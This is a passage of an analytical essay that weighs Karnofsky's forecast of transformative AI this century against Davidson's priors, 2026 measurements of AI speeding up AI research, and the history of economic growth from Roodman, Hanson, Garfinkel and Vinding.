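The most obvious objection is that the inputs are subjective, and Davidson agrees. He calls all his arguments for the first-trial probability fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the report, also warns that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the result.

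That is a good reason not to trust the 8% as a precise figure, but a weaker reason to think the burden of proof is enormous. If only calendar years count as trials, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 8.9% by 2036, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. Getting down to 0.8% requires a first-trial probability of 1/2,000, which means believing in 1956 that AGI would probably need about 2,000 years of work. It is reasonable to give that view some weight, but it is hard to see how anyone could have been confident of it, given how much science has achieved in the last two centuries.

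A more technical objection is that the chance of success surely wasn't the same in 1957 as it is now. If AGI requires many separate achievements, early success was nearly impossible. Davidson tried models that require several achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first century fixed. With two independent achievements the 4.2% rises to 5.4%, and with a hundred it rises to 6.9%, because the probability moves from the early decades to the later ones. But these models don't include any evidence about how many achievements are still missing. Someone who knows that most of them are missing should use a lower figure, and Davidson accepts that his near-term figures are too high for this reason. He deliberately left such knowledge out of the prior because it is part of the detailed evidence to be considered afterward.

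The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, one of three academics who reviewed the report, objected more fundamentally to using a single number at all. He called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen and thought its estimate was probably as reasonable as any other single number, but he wouldn't bet money on it. A coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias both get a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, though we know much more about the fair one. Halpern would keep a set of probability distributions with a weight on each, and choose actions that limit how much we could regret them.

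He also suspected that important factors were missing, and that ten smart people would soon think of more. For example, a government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI. Davidson agreed and said his results should count as one perspective, not a comprehensive analysis. He replied that he had used a single number because he wanted to begin with the simplest version, and that comparing decision rules would have meant modelling the possible actions and their payoffs.

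He gave Halpern a small example. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Suppose also that AGI is near on only one of five equally weighted views. The expected value of investing is then 3/5, less than the 1 from not investing, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. Under Halpern's approach, the worst regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so investing is the better choice. The objection is therefore a weak reason to ignore the forecast. It makes the probability less trustworthy, but it can also strengthen the case for preparing even when the probability is low.

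### What has happened in AI since 2021

Davidson's prior leaves out everything AI systems can do, so their progress since 2021 can count towards the factor of 8. The most relevant evidence is about whether AI can do AI research, because Karnofsky's argument for PASTA depends on AI speeding up that research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures this inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25%). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run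 checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says humans are still central to AI development. These results are well short of PASTA, but success rates at least doubled in seven months, which is evidence that the field has not stalled.

METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

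There are good reasons for caution about the size of the effect. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

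Results like these supply a factor of 8 if they are eight times as likely in a world that gets transformative AI by 2100 as in one that doesn't, which seems plausible. If transformative AI is more than 74 years away, it would be quite a coincidence for AI to be doing a real share of AI research already. The best alternative explanation is a plateau, in which AI masters tasks with clear answers and then gets stuck on the rest. The gap between 79% and 25% is consistent with that. But the plateau would have to last until 2100 to make Karnofsky wrong about this century, while ten years would be enough to rule out transformative AI by 2036. The new evidence therefore supports his two-thirds estimate much better than it supports a confident forecast of AGI within a decade. His estimate for 2036 was only 10%, which requires a factor of 2.3 from the updated prior of 4.6%.

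Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, after he wrote the post, and Clearer Thinking (2025) lists him as a member of the company's technical staff. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said people were potentially about to introduce "the second advanced species ever". Because of his stake, his later statements are weaker evidence for the forecast than measurements by people without one.

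## What the history of economic growth implies

Sceptics can also point to economic growth, which has been a few percent a year for more than two centuries. Karnofsky thinks PASTA could push it to 100% a year or more. The world economy would then double every year, rather than about every 23 years as it does at 3% growth. The world has never changed that fast, and sceptics can argue that if AI were about to cause such a change, growth should already be picking up. Instead, it has been stagnating in the richest countries. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable view, and it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that put transformative AI in 2036 or earlier.

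His main reply is that two centuries is a small part of economic history. Growth has mostly accelerated over the last ten thousand years, and if the acceleration resumed, the economy could be growing extremely fast within decades. On this reading, the recent steady growth might be a "blip".

### Roodman's curve

The projection behind this reply comes from David Roodman, a colleague of Karnofsky's at Open Philanthropy. He presented it in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) and, for general readers, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His data cover gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period it rose from $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on about 4 million people living on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion.

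Roodman's model lets the growth rate depend on the size of the economy, *y*. Without its random shocks and a small term for depreciation, it is

$$\text{growth rate} = s\,y^{B}$$

where *s* is a constant and *B* is the "scale effect". If *B* is 0, growth is steady. If *B* is above 0, bigger economies grow faster. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, which means that the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes about 3.5 times as large.

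The economic reason for a positive *B* is that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Roodman gives the example of an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. If all four inputs double, output quadruples, because there are twice as many workers and machines and each is twice as productive. With four times as much output to reinvest, the next generation can add four units of each input instead of one. Each input then triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold.

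Growth like this reaches infinity in a finite time. With *B* at 0.55, each doubling of the economy takes about 68% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years. Roodman's median date for the "explosion" is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Under the fitted model, the probability that it never happens is 1 in 10^69.

On the simplified curve, the growth rate in any year is

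$$\frac{1}{B \times \text{years left before 2047}}$$

That gives growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%, for 2019 and 1/(0.55 × 21), or about 8.7%, for 2026. The next three doublings of the world economy would take roughly 6.7, 4.5 and 3.1 years. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% growth for 2026, a rate the curve passed in about 1988.

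Roodman is open about such failures. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated later growth, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high, and since 1990 it has been unexpectedly low. The model's median date for the explosion has also moved later. It was 2031 when Roodman used data only up to 2000, and adding the next 19 years of data pushed it back by 16 years.

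David Roodman reads his model's projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could shoot up or collapse. He doesn't believe that output will actually become infinite. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up to the model, the simulated economy took off and then crashed.

In an earlier version of this exercise, published in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. They projected that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has just arrived. They apparently chose the date as a joke, but the curve did fit the data. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after they published, and has since fallen by about half.

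### Why growth stopped accelerating

The population forecast failed because people stopped having more children as they grew richer. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same change to explain why economic growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, better farming techniques fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as they became wealthier. New ideas then made people richer but no longer increased the population, which ended the feedback loop that had been speeding up growth.

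Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that this is because the number of researchers has kept rising while new ideas have become harder to find, and the two effects have roughly cancelled out. This explanation counts against the "blip" reading, because if population growth slows this century as the United Nations projects, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and economic growth should slow as a result.

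Roodman's curve is a poor guide to when growth might take off, because it assumes that extra output still produces extra people. Even ignoring this problem, the date should be later, because the full model put growth in 2020 at about 7%, while the actual average for recent years was about 3.5%. When Davidson made the model start from 3.5%, the median date for growth of 30% a year moved from 2043 to about 2075. Starting from 2%, which is closer to growth in the leading economies, moved it to 2110 or later.

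Davidson thinks AI could restore the loop, as Karnofsky expects PASTA to, with new ideas leading to more AI systems instead of more people. He also finds that standard models of growth since 1900 often predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. In those models, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are only so many people to use them, and AI would remove that limit.

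The condition is demanding because AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including starting companies, running factories and doing cutting-edge science. If a few essential tasks still needed people, those tasks could hold back everything else.

Davidson concludes that both stagnation and "explosive" growth, which he defines as growth above 30% a year, are plausible this century. In his shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he gives AI at least a 10% chance of causing explosive growth by 2100, and gives at least a 25% chance to a slowdown in which the economy takes about 50 years to double. Economists had been much more confident of ordinary growth. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, every expert was 90% sure that average growth in income per person up to 2100 would stay below 5% a year, and the average estimate was 2.1%. But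 the survey showed them only twentieth-century data and didn't mention AI. The experts also rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

The 10% can't serve as a prior for Karnofsky's forecast. Davidson gets it by multiplying two probabilities: a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time, and a more than one-third chance that growth then explodes. The first is already a forecast about AI, so using the 10% to judge AI forecasts would be circular. The second is more useful, because it shows that even given human-level AI, Davidson was willing to commit only to odds of explosive growth somewhat better than one in three.

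### Whether there was one long acceleration

Some critics doubt that the long acceleration happened at all. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel looked at several data sets on early growth, including archaeological ones, and found "very little empirical support" for a smooth acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. Much of the evidence is guesswork. As far as he could tell, the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE in a classic 1993 paper on the subject ultimately came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

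The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed in the comments that the data from 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to use, since a 50% error in the population for the year 1 could eliminate the apparent speed-up. But growth kept rising for centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and he thought continuous acceleration fitted that period better than a few separate phases of steady growth. In another comment, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, although any value above 0 leads to an explosion. Roodman accepted that growth might have accelerated in separate episodes, and that all of them might be over.

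Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes world history as three periods of steady growth in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In his preferred version of the model, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and doubles every 6.3 years under industry once that mode fully takes over. Each later mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another jump of similar size followed, the economy would double about every two weeks.

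So the forecast is no less extreme if we replace the smooth curve with separate jumps, but it is less reliable, because Hanson is extrapolating from two or three transitions. When he used the amount of growth in earlier modes to estimate when the next should begin, his preferred version gave 1976 or 1996.

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky responds that his argument would be somewhat weaker, but would survive, if growth had not accelerated smoothly. Either smooth acceleration or a few separate jumps would be enough to show that steady growth is not a law. That seems right, but the difference affects the size of the burden. Someone who sees two jumps, farming and industry, in about 10,000 years and counts every century equally would put the probability of a third in any given century at about 2%. Raising that to two thirds takes a Bayes factor of about 100. Counting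 centuries equally is too harsh, for the same reason that a Bronze Age year shouldn't count as much as a modern one in the search for AGI, so 100 is better read as a high estimate of the burden than as a typical one.

### The last three doublings

The best evidence against another acceleration is that growth has slowed since the 1960s. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Magnus Vinding, who writes on ethics and the long-term future, notes that the world economy was growing at about 6% a year in 1965 and has doubled three times since, while growth has fallen to about 3%. He says that three doublings had always brought faster growth before, apart from rare fluctuations, so growth may already have passed its peak.

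Growth fell far short of what Roodman's scale effect predicts. With *B* at 0.55, three doublings of output should have raised the growth rate from 6% to about 19%.

Davidson notes that growth also seems to have slowed for the thousand years after 1 CE and then recovered. But the economy probably didn't double in that time, so the episode hardly counts against a claim about doublings. A better reply is that about a third of the recent fall in growth reflects slower population growth, which has dropped by about one percentage point since the late 1960s. Some of the rest probably reflects fading catch-up growth in poorer countries. These causes explain the slowdown without implying that fast growth is impossible, but they also give no reason to expect it to return unless something makes up for the slower population growth.

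Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, adds that progress in computing, the technology most likely to cause such an explosion, was slowing down. The performance of the 500th-fastest supercomputer grew exponentially until about 2010 and more slowly afterwards. By 2021 the 500 fastest machines combined were less powerful than the single fastest would have been on the old trend. Many other technologies are close to physical limits. Electric motors, for example, already turn about 90% of their energy into useful work.

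Part of this case is out of date. Vinding thought that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had stopped growing after 2018, but developers have since used far more. They did so largely by spending more, and spending on chips can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever. The slowdown in hardware is still a reason to doubt that the recent pace of AI progress can last for decades, but it is weaker evidence about what AI can do with the computers people can already afford to build.

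Karnofsky accepted much of Vinding's argument. He said that if current economic trends were all he had to go on, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at "maybe 5-10%". He agreed that the slowdown was important and said that without it he would have written the series very differently. But he disagreed about how much the slowdown proves. The growth models he relies on already assume that ideas are getting harder to find, so he wanted a quantitative argument that this effect is strong enough to prevent an explosion even with AI. He was claiming only that research could speed up enough to produce something as transformative as digital people, not that motors or solar panels would become many times more efficient.

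The 5–10% is the most important number in this part of the debate because it separates what economic history contributes from what the evidence about AI contributes. If a reader treats a growth explosion as equivalent to transformative AI, going from 10% to two thirds takes a Bayes factor of 18, and going from 5% takes 38. Both are more than the factor of 8 from Davidson's central estimate for AGI, and the larger is about the same as the factor at his low end. This is a substantial burden, and all the evidence that meets it has to be about AI itself.

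Karnofsky therefore uses the history of growth to answer an objection, and his forecast needs other support. Sceptics say that a growth explosion is so far outside experience that no rough estimate of AI progress could make it likely. To answer them, Karnofsky needs only to show that the starting probability is a few percent rather than one in a million, and the history of growth is enough for that even if Garfinkel is right about the early data. It isn't enough to date an explosion, because the past acceleration depended on a feedback loop that broke in the nineteenth century, and estimating when a new one might start requires a forecast about AI. So Roodman's date of 2047 is not independent support for Karnofsky's 50% by 2060.

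### AI in today's growth figures

A sceptic in 2021 could say that AI wasn't yet speeding up the economy, and that is still true of the world as a whole. Hou Xintong (2026), reporting on the IMF's October forecasts in Yicai, puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026. The IMF expects the United States, where much of the AI industry is based, to grow by 2.3% this year and next. Its economists think AI is raising demand for now, through companies' heavy spending on chips and data centres. They say it is not yet clear whether AI will also raise productivity, which every model of explosive growth requires.

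These figures are decent evidence against a growth explosion in the next few years and much weaker evidence about 2060. A fast-growing sector barely affects total growth while it is small. Christiano gave the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. If it were a thousandth of the economy, it would add at most a tenth of a percentage point to growth, which nobody would notice. It would add at least five points if it were a tenth of the economy, and it would take only about seven to thirteen years to reach that share. Both Karnofsky and his critics would expect ordinary growth in 2026, so seeing it does little to settle which of them is right.

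In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason why growth figures might stay ordinary for much longer. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Because they identify what would hold growth back, theirs is a stronger objection to explosive growth than the long record of 3% a year.

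How far the Kapoor argument applies to PASTA depends on whether AI has to work through existing organisations. An AI system that designs a drug still needs hospitals to run the trials, but one that finds a better way to train AI systems can have an effect as soon as a single company adopts it. The argument is therefore less convincing for AI research, where Karnofsky expects the feedback loop to start, than for the economy as a whole.

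The historical record also counts more heavily against explosive growth than against Karnofsky's forecast. Electrification took about 70 years in Britain and the United States, from 1880 to 1950. If AI spread as slowly from now on, it would finish reshaping the economy in the 2090s without growth ever coming near 30% a year. Growth never came near that rate during the Industrial Revolution either, which Karnofsky uses as an example of a transformation.
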